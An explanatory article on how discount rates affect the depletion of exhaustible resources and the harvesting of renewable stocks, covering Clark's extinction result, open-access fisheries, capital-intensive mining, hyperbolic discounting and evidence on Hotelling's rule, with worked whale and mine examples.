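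A planner who discounts will not choose this path. Along it, the return on capital, aY/K, starts at 6%, falls to 2% after 100 years and 1% after 250, and approaches zero as capital accumulates. By the Ramsey equation, a planner keeps consumption constant only while the return equals ρ, and lets it decline when the return is lower. The return eventually falls below any constant positive ρ, however small. As *The Malleability of Undiscounted Utilitarianism* notes, consumption then approaches zero in the long run, although people could have kept it from ever falling. If they also needed some minimum to survive, consumption would eventually fall below it, though a planner who knew about the minimum might choose differently.

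A planner with a ρ of zero may want to save even more than Solow's path requires. On that path, investment in new capital equals the value of the resource used up. D'Autume and Schubert (2008), in *Zero discounting and optimal paths of depletion of an exhaustible resource*, study a planner who does not discount but accepts some inequality between generations, in a model where people also value the remaining stock for its own sake. They find that she should invest more than the value of the resource used up, leaving the earliest generations worse off.

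All of this depends on how well capital can replace the resource. If machines wear out, people have to replace them from output that depends on a shrinking supply, and consumption can collapse unless technology improves fast enough. The standard version also assumes that extraction is free, and so predicts that resource use will fall steadily. Hart (2016), in *Non-renewable resources in the long run*, points out that global use of metals and energy has instead grown roughly in line with global output.

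A permanent substitute for the resource limits the damage that impatience can do. *Exhaustible Resource Allocation, Intergenerational Equity, and Sustainability* describes a numerical model in which people can use solar energy as well as the exhaustible stock. Greater impatience still exhausts the stock sooner, but output and welfare decline only until they reach a steady level.

The planner may not know when a substitute will arrive. Dasgupta and Heal found that if the substitute will make existing capital worthless, this uncertainty works like an addition to the discount rate until it arrives, much as the risk of losing an oil field does for its owner. Even a patient planner then has a reason to use the resource faster. In Koopmans's model, the prospect of a substitute would also give the planner more reason to make the stock last, because people have to be alive when the substitute arrives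 to benefit from it, and each additional year of survival would give them another chance of reaching that day.

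## Clark's result on harvesting a species to extinction

Unlike a planner with a finite stock, the owner of a fish or whale population can live off its growth. Economists once thought that a sole owner, one decision-maker who controls the whole stock and bears all the later effects of today's harvest, would do roughly that. According to Munro and Sumaila's *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics* (2015), James Crutchfield and Arnold Zellner concluded in a 1962 study of the Pacific halibut fishery that such an owner would never fish a stock below the size that gives the largest sustainable catch, however high her discount rate.

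The Canadian mathematician Colin Clark disputed this in 1971. Clark (1973), in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, went further and showed that an owner who wants only to maximize profit may do best by killing every animal she has. Many economists at first treated the result as a curiosity. Swanson (1994), in *The Economics of Extinction Revisited and Revised*, credits it with providing the framework for most later work on the subject.

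### Logistic growth

In the logistic model, a population of x animals grows each year by

F(x) = rx(1 − x/K)

The intrinsic growth rate, r, is the proportional yearly growth of a population when it is small and uncrowded. The carrying capacity, K, is the population size at which natural growth stops. (In Solow's model, K stood for capital.)

In an imaginary whale species with an r of 5% and a K of 200,000, a population of 10,000 adds 475 whales a year, or nearly 5%. A population of 100,000 adds 2,500, which is only 2.5% but the most this species can add in a year. At 180,000, crowding cuts yearly growth to 900, and at 200,000 births equal deaths.

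The maximum sustainable yield is the largest harvest that natural growth can replace every year. In the logistic model it equals rK/4, taken from a stock of K/2, which here is 2,500 whales a year. Clark (2013) points out in *Mathematics and Resource Management* that this harvest is sustainable only if the stock starts large enough. If whalers take 2,500 a year from a population of 90,000, which adds only 2,475, the population shrinks, its growth falls further behind the catch, and eventually no whales are left.

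### The stock as capital

Suppose for now that catching a whale costs nothing and that every whale sells for the same price, p, however many the owner sells. If she kills one more whale this year and invests the money at a return of δ, she earns δp a year from then on. If she leaves it in the sea, the yearly growth of the stock changes by F′(x), the slope of the growth curve, and she can sell that many more whales every year. She is indifferent when

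F′(x) = r(1 − 2x/K) = δ

Solving for x gives the stock she should keep:

x* = (K/2)(1 − δ/r)

The price does not affect how many whales the owner keeps, because a higher price raises the value of a dead whale and of a living one's offspring in the same proportion. At a discount rate δ of zero, she keeps 100,000 whales and takes the maximum sustainable yield. At 2% she keeps 60,000, at 4% 20,000, and at 5% none.

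To see why, suppose she has 100,000 whales. She can take 2,500 a year forever, or kill them all at once and bank the money. At 5% interest, the bank pays her the price of 5,000 whales every year, twice what the living stock would earn her.

On this comparison, killing all the whales earns more than the sustainable catch at any interest rate above 2.5%. But the owner can also keep some of the whales, and a smaller population grows faster in percentage terms. At 4%, killing all 100,000 earns her interest worth 4,000 whales a year. If she kills 80,000 and keeps 20,000, she earns interest worth 3,200 whales and can catch 900 more each year, for a total of 4,100. At 5%, keeping some whales no longer earns her more, because even a very small herd grows at slightly less than 5%.

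Clark and Munro (1975), in *The economics of fishing and modern capital theory*, derived investment rules for an owner whose stock is not yet at x*. If she has more than x* whales, she should catch them as fast as her fleet can until the stock falls to x*, then take only the yearly growth. If she has fewer, she should stop hunting until the stock recovers to x*. Unlike the harvesting agents in Tannira and Bettencourt's model, she gains nothing by spreading the catch over time, because every whale brings the same price.

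The editor of a leading economics journal had rejected the paper with scorn. Its model is perhaps the one most widely used to propose target stocks for fisheries, according to Ekeland, Karp and Sumaila (2011) in *Equilibrium management of fisheries with altruistic overlapping generations*. Following it can require severe restrictions. An owner with a δ of 2% who takes over a stock of 20,000 whales would have to close the fishery for 27 years to let the stock grow to 60,000. Looking back with Sumaila forty years later, Munro thought readers were right to be uneasy about such closures.

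### When scarce animals cost more to catch

Whalers have to search longer as whales become scarce. Let E be fishing effort, such as the number of days that boats spend at sea. Each unit of effort costs c and catches a fixed fraction, q, of the stock, so the yearly catch is qEx. The cost of catching one whale is then

C(x) = c/(qx)

which doubles whenever the stock halves. Suppose that a whale sells for $10,000 and costs $1,000 to catch when the sea is full. It costs $2,000 to catch when 100,000 whales are left and $10,000 when 20,000 are left. The ratio c/(pqK), which is 0.1 here, is the cost of catching a whale in a full sea as a share of its price.

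The owner now has a second reason to leave a whale alive. A larger stock makes all the others cheaper to catch, which economists call the stock effect. The full condition for the best stock is

F′(x) + [−C′(x)·F(x)]/[p − C(x)] = δ

The second term is the yearly saving on catching costs from one more living whale, divided by the resource rent the owner would earn by killing it. Both are percentage returns, and she keeps whales until the sum of the two terms falls to her discount rate.

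With a δ of 5%, the best stock is 50,000 whales. Each whale costs $4,000 to catch, so the rent is $6,000. Leaving one more whale in the sea adds 0.025 whales to yearly growth, which is worth $150. It also lowers the cost of catching each whale by 8 cents, which saves another $150 on a yearly catch of 1,875 whales. The owner therefore earns $300 a year by giving up $6,000, a return of 5%.

For logistic growth the condition has an explicit solution. Writing b for c/(pqK),

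x* = (K/4)·{1 + b − δ/r + √[(1 + b − δ/r)² + 8bδ/r]}

When b is zero and δ is below r, this reduces to the earlier formula.

| Discount rate (δ) | Whales kept if catching is free | Whales kept if c/(pqK) = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 110,000 |
| 2% | 60,000 | 80,000 |
| 4% | 20,000 | 57,700 |
| 5% | 0 | 50,000 |
| 10% | 0 | 32,600 |
| 20% | 0 | 25,400 |
| Infinite | 0 | 20,000 |

With catching costs included, a perfectly patient owner keeps more whales than the maximum sustainable yield requires, because whales are cheaper to catch when they are plentiful. But she keeps fewer than that once δ exceeds about 0.6%, so Crutchfield and Zellner's claim fails even when catching is costly. Modest catching costs do prevent extinction at the other end of the table, where δ is 10%, twice the whales' intrinsic growth rate, and the owner still keeps about 16% of K.

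### Open access and infinite impatience

The last row of the table is also the outcome when nobody owns the whales. Economists call a resource open access if anyone may harvest it, so that no user gains by leaving some for later. The Canadian economist Scott Gordon came to the problem in the summer of 1951, when he surveyed the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island for a government board. He found that the number of lobster traps and fishermen had grown substantially while the catch had not risen in years. *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024) traces his path from that survey to the theory that made him famous.

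Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, attributed overfishing to the fact that fisheries open to everyone yield no rent. As long as a whale sells for more than it costs to catch, another boat can make money by joining the hunt. More boats mean fewer whales and higher costs for everybody, and boats stop joining only when the price equals the cost, p = c/(qx). The stock is then

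x = c/(pq)

In the example, this stock is 20,000 whales. The whalers can take 900 a year, and each whale costs them $10,000 to catch and sells for the same amount. A perfectly patient sole owner would keep a stock of 110,000, take 2,475 a year and make a profit of about $20 million a year. Parent and colleagues show that the biologist Milner Schaefer combined the economics of fishing with the logistic model three years after Gordon's work, though economists often credit Gordon with doing so.

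Clark calls the economics of such a fishery upside down. In most industries a higher price leads to more productive capacity. Here, if the price of a whale doubles to $20,000, boats keep hunting until only 10,000 whales are left, and the sustainable catch falls from 900 to 475.

A sole owner who cares only about this season reduces the stock to the same level, as the economist Anthony Scott argued in 1955 without equations. She takes every whale that sells for more than it costs to catch. The optimality condition gives the same answer. As the stock approaches 20,000, the rent on a whale approaches zero, and even a small yearly saving on catching costs is a very high percentage return on that rent. An owner with a δ of 50% therefore stops at about 21,900 whales, and an infinitely impatient one at 20,000.

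The reasons differ, however. In an open-access fishery, even a patient whaler has no reason to spare a whale, because somebody else will take it. Making those whalers more patient would therefore not save any whales, whereas making a sole owner more patient would.

### The conditions for extinction

Catching costs protect the whales in this example because they rise without limit as the stock shrinks. Clark's 1973 result concerns animals that remain profitable to catch down to the last one. As Munro and Sumaila report it, killing the entire stock maximizes a sole owner's profit if

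p > C(0) and δ > 2r

where C(0) is the cost of catching an animal when almost none are left. Munro and Sumaila also give a lower threshold, δ > r, but they derive it for animals that cost the same to catch however few remain. In that case there is no stock effect, and the owner compares δ with F′(x) alone, which is never above r.

The factor of 2 allows for the stock effect. This effect's contribution to the owner's return is the percentage by which a 1% larger stock raises the rent, multiplied by the stock's yearly percentage growth. That growth is at most r. The rent rises by at most 1% if p exceeds C(0) and each additional animal in the sea lowers the catching cost by no more than the one before. The stock effect therefore adds at most another r, so if δ is above 2r, no stock earns enough to be worth keeping.

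If p exceeds C(0) and δ is below r, the last few animals multiply faster than money does, and the owner keeps some. If δ is between r and 2r, whether she keeps any depends on how the cost of catching them rises as they become scarcer. Suppose a whale still sells for $10,000, and the cost of catching one rises linearly from $1,000 in a full sea to $9,000 for the last whale. If the owner can hunt as fast as she likes, she keeps about 31,000 whales at a δ of 5.8% and none at 5.9%.

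The stock drops suddenly because a small herd is a worse investment than a medium-sized one. At 5.8%, the first 9,000 or so whales return less than money in the bank, and the next 22,000 return more. The owner accepts the poor return on the first group to get the good return on the second. At a slightly higher δ, keeping both groups becomes unprofitable overall, so a small change in the owner's discount rate can decide whether a species survives.

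Whether p exceeds C(0) depends on how the animals live. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, considers it plausible that when fish are scattered over the ocean, the catch per fisherman approaches zero as the stock vanishes. Peruvian anchovy gather in schools, so fishermen who find a school may catch about as much when few schools are left, possibly until the last catch.

Sinn was responding to a 1977 article by Vernon Smith, who had concluded that a species with a low enough growth rate should end up extinct. Smith assumed that doubling both the fishermen and the fish would double the catch, just as doubling workers and machines doubles a factory's output. Sinn objected that the ocean stays the same size. With twice as many fish per square mile, each fisherman is likely to catch more, so the total catch more than doubles. When Sinn changed only this assumption in Smith's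 model, extinction was never the best plan, however slowly the species grew.

Clark reached a more general version of this point in 2010, during a dispute over how often real fisheries are at risk. Suppose that the catch is

h = qE^α·x^β

An α below 1 means boats get in each other's way, and a β below 1 means fish don't become proportionally harder to find as they get scarcer, as with schooling species. Munro and Sumaila report that if α + β is greater than 1, extinction is never optimal at any discount rate δ. If the sum is 1 or less, some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes extinction optimal.

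To wipe out a population, an owner has to keep taking a larger share of it than growth replaces. Whether the owner does this depends on how the cost per fish of taking a fixed share, say a tenth, changes as the stock x shrinks. In this model, that cost is proportional to x^((1 − α − β)/α). If α + β is greater than 1, the cost per fish rises without limit as the stock shrinks, and at some point the owner stops. If α + β equals 1, as Smith assumed, the cost per fish stays the same however small the stock gets.

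Costs that rise without limit protect a species only if it can recover from low numbers. Sinn notes that some species may need a minimum population to survive. If hunting is still profitable at that minimum, hunters can doom the species even though chasing the last animals would never be profitable.

Clark's conditions also assume that profit rises in proportion to the catch. *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) studies an owner who gains less from each extra animal caught in the same year, for instance because a large catch lowers the price. If δ is above r, she still does best to exterminate a small stock but may do best to keep a large one. *On Conservation of Renewable Resources with Stock-Dependent Return and Non-Concave Production* (Olson and Roy, 1994) also describes cases where it is best to conserve a stock whose growth rate is below the owner's discount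 rate.

### Blue whales, private firms and governments

Clark's best-known example was the blue whale. According to Perrings and Kinzig (2018), in *Biological Conservation and Economic Theory*, he concluded that it could be optimal to drive the species to economic extinction because its population grew slowly compared with the return on other assets. Only the rising cost of finding the remaining whales prevented complete extinction. Likewise, at high discount rates, the owner of the imaginary species leaves a remnant because it is too expensive to hunt. That protection is weaker if the fleet can cover its costs by hunting a more common species, since killing a rare whale it happens to meet then costs almost nothing extra.

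Perrings and Kinzig point out that Clark also assumed whale prices would not rise fast enough to make up for the whales' slow growth. In their version of the condition, which combines his reasoning with Hotelling's, an owner with no catching costs compares δ with the growth of the stock plus the growth of the price. If the price of whales rises by 1% a year indefinitely, an owner with a δ of 5% needs only a 4% return from the stock itself. She then keeps 20,000 of the imaginary whales instead of killing them all, as she would if the price were constant.

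In a second 1973 article, *The Economics of Overexploitation*, Clark argued that private firms were likely to use high discount rates. He concluded that conserving living resources would require continual public supervision of catches and stocks. This weakens the case for solving the problem of open access by giving each fishery a single private owner. Ownership ends the race between boats, but the owner can still catch and sell off the stock and invest the money elsewhere.

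A government that managed the stock purely for profit would make the same calculation, but Munro and Sumaila give two reasons to expect it to keep more animals than a private firm would. The first is that society's discount rate is probably lower than a firm's. If catching whales costs nothing, a manager who used the British government's 3% discount rate would keep 40,000 of the imaginary whales, while a firm that wanted a 10% return would keep none.

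A society's effective discount rate depends on whether its members care about people not yet born. Ekeland and colleagues model a series of decision-makers, each controlling only the current harvest. With a pure time preference, ρ, of 2% and a yearly risk of death of 1.3%, people who care only about themselves manage the stock as if they discounted at 3.3%. In a population of constant size, people who care about the unborn, however little or much, manage it as if they discounted at 2%. In the whale example without catching costs, the stock is 34,000 at 3.3% and 60,000 at 2%.

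How much each decision-maker cares about the unborn doesn't affect the result, because each one only chooses between harvesting now and harvesting a moment later. Over such a short delay, newborns replace the people who die, and even someone who applies a high discount rate to the welfare of the unborn discounts it very little.

Munro and Sumaila's other reason is that people value the existence of a species, and a private owner usually cannot charge them for it. Fisher (1987), in *Aspects of Species Extinction*, adds the value of a living stock's genetic variety, which is greater when the stock is larger. For example, wheat in the American Northwest loses its resistance to rust, a fungal disease, within about five years, and breeders have to restore it from wild varieties. Fisher shows that counting such benefits always raises the best stock size, although extinction remains possible if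 the benefits are small. If each living whale were worth $300 a year to the public, that would be a 3% return on its $10,000 price. With a δ of 5% and no catching costs, a government that counted this benefit would keep 60,000 whales, while a private owner who could not collect the money would keep none.

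## Models in which impatience does not decide the outcome

In Hotelling's and Clark's models, a higher discount rate, δ, changes only how much an owner values later profits, not what extraction costs, and the outcome depends mostly on how δ compares with growth. Economists have since found models in which an impatient owner uses up a stock more slowly than a patient one, or keeps a species that grows more slowly than money in the bank, and others in which even a patient owner loses the species.

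### Mines that need capital

A mine needs shafts, trucks and a processing plant before it yields anything, and its owner pays for them with money that could have earned a return elsewhere. Suppose a plant costs $1,000 for each unit of ore it can produce a year, never wears out, and can always be sold for what it cost. An owner with a δ of 5% then gives up $50 a year for each unit of yearly output, and one with a δ of 10% gives up $100, so extraction costs the more impatient owner more.

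The effect on depletion can be large. In the second worked example for Hotelling's rule, competing owners had 100 units. Buyers wanted 10 units a year at a price of zero and none at price b, when they switched to a substitute. Here b is $200, and the plant is the only cost of extraction.

| Discount rate (δ) | Cost per unit | Extraction at the start (units a year) | Years until the stock runs out | Years if extraction were free |
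|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20 | 4.7 | 37.5 | 35.3 |
| 5% | $50 | 5.7 | 28.5 | 24.0 |
| 10% | $100 | 4.7 | 29.5 | 18.4 |
| 15% | $150 | 2.5 | 46.7 | 16.1 |

Up to a discount rate δ of about 7%, impatience shortens the life of the stock, as Hotelling's rule predicts. Above that, the cost of capital has the stronger effect, so ore lasts longer under owners who discount at 15% than under those who discount at 2%. At 20%, mining costs as much as the substitute, so nobody mines.

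Farzin (1984), in *The Effect of the Discount Rate on Depletion of Exhaustible Resources*, also allowed for the capital that producers of the substitute need. He showed that a higher δ always slows depletion in at least two ranges of stock size, one where the stock is very small and one where it is very large. When little ore is left, its price is close to the cost of the substitute. When there is a huge amount, the rent is tiny and the price is close to the cost of extraction. A higher δ raises both costs, so in either case buyers pay more and use less. A higher δ also lowers the rent, but this outweighs the rise in costs only at stock sizes in between, where the rent is a large enough part of the price.

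Suppose the substitute needs the same $1,000 plant plus $450 of other costs per unit, and buyers use 10(1 − p/1,000) units a year at a price of p. With 5 units in the ground, raising the owners' discount rate from 5% to 10% lowers initial extraction from 5.2 to 5.0 units a year. With 100 units, the same change raises initial extraction from 7.4 to 8.0. With 1,000 units, it lowers initial extraction from 9.5 to 9.0.

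How the discount rate δ affects extraction depends partly on how much capital an industry uses. A higher δ speeds extraction by making later profits count for less, but slows it by making capital more expensive. In *The discount rate and resource extraction*, Stollery (1990) simulated the copper and bituminous coal industries to see which effect was larger. At the discount rates he estimated, the two effects roughly cancelled out, so a change in δ barely altered extraction. If that is right, a mining company with a higher δ than society's doesn't necessarily dig too fast. Records of actual mines and oil fields provide a separate test from the simulation.

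The argument applies to facilities that owners have not yet built or could still sell. A company that has already drilled its wells gets no money back by leaving them idle, so a higher discount rate gives it only the usual reason to pump faster.

Kellogg (2024), in *End Of Oil*, studies two opposing effects of an expected fall in oil demand. Producers have a reason to sell before demand falls, which economists call the green paradox, but they also have less reason to drill wells that pay off over decades. With the inputs that have the strongest empirical support, the loss of drilling outweighs the rush to sell. The rush raises total extraction substantially only if investments have short time horizons and producers discount at about the rate on US Treasury bills, which is very low for a private company. The low discount rate is probably necessary because an impatient producer saves little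 oil for later anyway, so an expected fall in later prices hardly changes its plans.

### A forest on a fixed lease

Timber provides an exception that doesn't depend on the cost of capital. Bulte and van Soest (1996), in *A Note on High Discount Rates and Depletion of Primary Forests*, model a company that may log a tropical forest for 50 years, after which the government wants the land clear for farming. The untouched primary forest has valuable old trees but no net growth, because decay offsets new growth. Once the company has taken the big trees, the younger ones get more light, and this secondary forest grows by 5% a year.

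A higher discount rate δ gives the company the usual reason to sell the old timber sooner. But when it logs a hectare of primary forest, it also gains a hectare of young forest to harvest later, and a higher δ makes that second harvest worth less today. In the numerical solution, raising δ first lengthens the time the primary forest lasts, then shortens it. Bulte and van Soest suggest this might explain why a 1994 cross-country study by Deacon found only weak evidence that insecure ownership speeds deforestation.

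The model's numbers are arbitrary. Because of the lease, no forest is left after 50 years, whatever the company's discount rate δ. Impatience affects only how quickly the company cuts the two kinds of forest and in what order.

### Discount rates that fall over time

People tend to discount the coming year more heavily than a year in the distant future. Economists call this hyperbolic discounting, and its effect on a resource depends on whether the planner sticks to her plans.

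Strulik (2017), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and the Time-Consistent Solution of Three Canonical Environmental Problems*, considers a planner who does. Her pure time preference, ρ, depends on the calendar date. In one example, it starts at 10.7% and after t years has fallen to

ρ(t) = 10.7%/(1 + 0.06t)

Strulik compares two planners managing a stock with logistic growth and an intrinsic growth rate, r, of 4%. One planner's discount rate, ρ, changes over time, while the other's is always 4.67%. Both would attach the same present value to an endless, constant stream of welfare, so neither is more impatient overall.

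The planner with the constant rate lets the stock shrink towards zero, because 4.67% is more than r. The other planner also runs it down at first, but she never takes the last of it, because an extra unit of harvest becomes more and more valuable as the harvest approaches zero. Her rate drops below 4% after 28 years, and the stock then recovers to half the carrying capacity K, where it provides the maximum sustainable yield.

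The falling rate also helps when extinction is not a danger. In a milder example, ρ starts at 4%, and the equivalent constant rate is 1.75%. The planner with the constant rate ends up with 28% of K, while the planner with the falling rate again ends up with 50%. The long-run stock depends on where the rate settles. If the rate levelled off at 5% instead of falling towards zero, the stock would dwindle.

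*The Optimal Extraction of Non-Renewable Resources Under Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dugan and Trimborn, 2020) applies the same method to an exhaustible resource. Suppose the stock is 100 units, extraction is free, and η, the planner's aversion to unequal consumption, is 1. With the rates from Strulik's first example, both planners start by extracting 4.67% of the stock a year. After 50 years, the planner with the falling rate has 34 units left and the planner with the constant rate has 10. The planner with the falling rate saves more because she knows she will care more about the later years when they come.

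Dugan and Trimborn find that the stock is always larger under the falling rate if η is at least 1, which they consider the realistic range. They also fitted a fuller model, which includes capital, to US data. In that model, the planner with the falling rate extracts a larger share of the stock for about the first 25 years and a smaller share after that.

### Plans that later selves abandon

These results hold only if a planner in year 50 uses the low rate that the schedule assigns to year 50. If the rate depends on the delay from the present instead, it starts at 10.7% again whenever she makes a new plan, so she always intends to be patient later but never is.

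In the example with 100 units, a planner who keeps restarting her plan takes 4.67% of what is left every year. After 50 years she has 10 units instead of the 34 she first intended to keep, the same as if her discount rate had been constant. If whatever she leaves grows by 4% a year, she still takes 4.67%, so the stock shrinks indefinitely. If she had kept to her first plan, she would have been taking less than 4% after three years, and the stock would have started to grow.

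Duncan, Hepburn and Papachristodoulou (2011) show in *Optimal harvesting of fish stocks under a time-varying discount rate* that repeated replanning can wipe out a fish stock. The planner reduces the stock while her discount rate is high, intending to let it recover later. Each new plan postpones the recovery and starts from a smaller stock, until the best plan is to catch every remaining fish. Duncan et al. relate this to the collapse of the Peruvian anchovy fishery in the 1970s.

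The same falling discount rates can therefore save a stock or destroy it. Strulik proposes that governments write the schedule of rates into a rule, because a rule is harder to change than a yearly harvest plan. This would work only if officials counted the years from the rule's adoption, because counting from each new decision would restart the schedule every time.

When several users share a stock, they can overuse it even if they all follow the same rule. In Strulik's model, n users cannot make binding agreements, and each takes a share (r + ρ)/(n + 1) of the stock per year if η is 2. With a constant ρ, the stock disappears if nρ is greater than r. When r is 4%, ten users who discount at only 0.5% a year destroy it. If their discount rates fall towards zero, the stock survives at an eleventh of K.

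### When the starting stock decides

An owner's best plan can also depend on how many animals she starts with. Suppose whales sell for $10,000 each, and the cost of catching one rises linearly from $1,000 in a full sea to $9,000 for the last whale. An owner with a discount rate (δ) of 5.8% keeps about 31,000 whales if she has that many. If she starts with 20,000, she lets them multiply for ten years, because that plan is worth $28.3 million today, slightly more than the $28.0 million she would make by killing them all. If she starts with 10,000, she would have to wait 25 years, and that plan is worth only $11.9 million today. Killing them all is worth $12.0 million, so she does that instead. The two plans are worth the same when she starts with about 12,000 whales.

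At a δ of 5.9%, this owner exterminates the whales whatever number she starts with, but only if she can sell them all at the full price. Killing the last 27,000 brings in $41.2 million, while harvesting only their growth is worth $40.8 million. If selling off the herd lowered the average price by more than about $16 a whale (less than 0.2% of the full price), she would do better to keep them.

Cropper modeled owners who gain less from each extra animal as the catch grows. She concluded that the discount rate matters less in this model than in Clark's, and the starting stock matters more. A sole owner who takes over a stock depleted by years of open access may therefore drive the species to extinction, even if the owner would have preserved it had they owned it from the start.

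### Stocks that are worth more than their growth

A larger stock makes each animal cheaper to catch, and this stock effect can outweigh a very high discount rate. Olson and Roy (1996), in *On Conservation of Renewable Resources with Stock-Dependent Return and Nonconcave Production*, show how growth and the stock effect combine when harvests take place once a year. At a stock that the owner wants to maintain,

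[1 + F′(x)]·(1 + s) = 1 + δ

where F′(x) is the yearly growth that one more animal adds. The stock effect, s, is what one more living animal adds to the year's profit, divided by what one more caught animal adds. If F′(x) is 10% and s is 30%, an owner with a δ of 43% is content to leave the animal alive.

In their numerical example, the species has an intrinsic growth rate of 10%.

| Discount rate (δ) | Small starting stock | Medium starting stock | Large starting stock |
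|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| 45% | Extinct | Survives | Survives |
| 47% | Extinct | Survives | Extinct |

At a discount rate of 10%, the owner of a small stock stops harvesting until it has recovered. At 45%, she catches all of it at once. At 47%, oddly, the owner of a large stock takes everything immediately. Fish are already cheap to catch when they are abundant, so she gains less from leaving one more fish than the owner of a medium stock does. She would leave so few that it would pay to catch the rest too.

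These discount rates are more than four times the intrinsic growth rate, but that comparison makes the stock effect look stronger than it is, because the species in the example grows slowly only when it is scarce. At 45% of K, the population grows by 30% a year, and at 30% of K, each additional animal adds 0.37 animals a year to growth. The stock effect has to make up only the difference between this 37% return and the 47% discount rate. The example does not contradict Clark's finding that extinction pays when δ exceeds 2r, because that finding assumes logistic growth, in which a population grows fastest proportionally when it is scarcest.

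Olson and Roy point out that a government can use taxes to influence whether an owner preserves a species, because the decision depends on profit as well as the species' growth. In models without a stock effect, the owner's profit function has little influence on whether the species survives.

Sinn objected to Vernon Smith's assumption that the catch per fisherman depends on the number of fish per fisherman. This assumption affects how strong the stock effect is when few fish are left. If nine tenths of the fish disappear, a crew one tenth the size catches as much per person as before, so fishing always remains profitable for some small crew.

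Sinn replaced this with a catch per fisherman that depends only on the fish stock, as Gordon had assumed. A fisherman then stops when he could earn as much elsewhere. Suppose he earns four times that amount when the stock is at its maximum, K. If his catch falls in proportion to the stock, he stops when a quarter of K is left. If it falls only with the square root of the stock, he stops when a sixteenth is left.

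### Slow recoveries and bad years

A low discount rate may not save a species that needs a minimum number of animals to survive. Cropper proved that if the stock is close enough to that minimum, extinction is the most profitable plan at any positive discount rate, even if the last animals would be infinitely expensive to catch. The owner only needs to profit from taking the stock below the minimum, because the remaining animals then die out on their own. Lewis and Schmalensee had stated the result in 1977, but their proof was wrong.

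A population just above its minimum hardly grows. Suppose a whale species needs 10,000 animals to survive, and each whale above that number adds at most 5% a year. The population needs at least 46 years to reach 20,000 if it starts at 11,000, and at least 138 years if it starts at 10,010. At a discount rate of 1%, a profit 138 years away is worth 25% of its face value today, and at 2% it is worth 6%. The wait grows longer as the stock gets closer to the minimum, and when the stock is close enough, even a very patient owner earns more by killing the whales now.

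Random changes in growth create a different danger. Mitra and Roy (2011), in *On risk aversion and the theory of optimal management of renewable resources*, study a stock that, when small, grows faster than its owner's discount rate even in the worst year. Without randomness, the owner would always let a small stock recover. They show that with random growth, if the owner is risk-averse enough, the stock will eventually fall below any given positive level, however large it is at the start.

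In the model, η also measures risk aversion, and the ηg term of the Ramsey equation helps to explain the result. After a bad year, the owner expects the next one to be better. If η is high, an extra unit next year is then worth much less to her than one now, so she harvests more than the stock has grown. Eventually a run of bad years will last long enough to bring the stock close to zero. The modeled stock can recover even from a fraction of one animal, but a real population would already be extinct.

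At ordinary discount rates, only an extreme aversion to risk guarantees this outcome. Suppose a small stock grows by 6% in the worst year and about 10% in the best, and the owner discounts at 5.5%. Mitra and Roy's formula then guarantees the outcome only if η is above about 36, whereas a meta-analysis that Strulik cites puts the average at about 2. A lower η may be enough, since the formula gives a sufficient but not a necessary condition. In Mitra and Roy's model, the outcome is impossible if η is below 1.

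In a second example, the owner's aversion to risk falls as her harvest grows, and she may be almost perfectly patient. If good years are good enough, a stock that starts above a certain safe level never falls below it. A stock that starts below that level declines in the worst years, and Mitra and Roy could not determine whether good years would eventually rescue it. Their later paper, *Stochastic Growth, Conservation of Capital and Convergence to a Positive Steady State* (2022), gives a much weaker condition, also dependent on risk aversion, that guarantees survival.

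### The assumption behind each exception

Each exception depends on a particular feature of the resource or its owner. Without that feature, the comparison between impatience and growth matters again.

| Exception | Assumption behind it | When it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Impatient owners deplete a mine more slowly | Extraction or the substitute needs new capital | The plant already exists and has no other use |
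| An impatient company spares old forest for longer | Logging creates a young forest that pays off later | The second harvest is worth little |
| A planner with a high initial rate preserves the stock | Her rate follows the calendar and falls below r | She restarts the schedule with each new plan |
| The starting stock decides | Profit depends on the size of the stock | Animals cost the same to catch however few remain |
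| A species survives a δ far above r | Abundant animals are much cheaper to catch, or growth is fastest at medium stocks | Animals gather in schools and grow fastest when scarce |
| A patient owner exterminates a species | The species needs a minimum population | The stock is well above the minimum |
| A patient owner's stock comes close to zero | Growth is random and the owner is very averse to risk | η is below 1 |

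## What the records of mines, oil fields and fisheries show

Economists can't directly observe the discount rate, δ, that the owner of a mine or a fishery uses, so they infer it from prices, the speed of extraction, or what happens where ownership is insecure. All of these also depend on other things, including new technology, market power and rivals who take whatever an owner leaves.

### A century of mineral prices

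If extraction costs stay the same, Hotelling's rule implies that the price of a mineral should rise faster than inflation. Economists have found no steady rise for most minerals. Livernois reviews their tests of the rule in *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule*. Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse found no upward trend between 1870 and 1957, although the rate of mining kept increasing. In 1982, Margaret Slade examined the prices of eleven metals and fuels from 1870 to 1978 and found that many had fallen until the 1960s and then started to rise. She suggested that better technology at first lowered costs faster than depletion raised them, and that depletion later had the larger effect.

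Later studies cast doubt on this U shape. A past trend helps to predict prices only if they return to it after a shock. Peter Berck and Michael Roberts added 13 years of data and found that most of the prices did not appear to return to their trends. Junsoo Lee, John List and Mark Strazicich then allowed for sudden breaks in the trends. They found that prices did follow trends between the breaks, but more of these trends went down than up. None of the eleven prices clearly rose throughout, though zinc came close.

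Even the direction of a price trend can depend on how economists adjust for inflation. Standard price indices overstate inflation, partly because they are slow to include new and better goods. With the usual indices, the real price of copper fell between 1870 and 2000. Peter Svedberg and John Tilton corrected for the overstatement and found that the real price rose over the same period.

From 2001 to 2007, copper prices rose by 26% a year after inflation and crude oil prices by 16%, which Livernois considers too fast for Hotelling's rule to explain.

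These trends say little about impatience, because δ barely affects a price's growth where the rent is a small part of the price.

### How discoveries and technology can hide the rule

Prices can follow Hotelling's rule and still show no upward trend if new deposits are found unexpectedly. In the earlier example, buyers spend $100 a year on a resource that costs nothing to extract. If its owners have 100 units and discount at 5%, the price starts at $20. After ten years it has reached $33, and 61 units are left. If prospectors then unexpectedly find another 39 units, the stock returns to 100 and the price falls back to $20. With a similar surprise every ten years, the price would still be between $20 and $33 a century later, although the owners had always expected it to rise by 5% a year.

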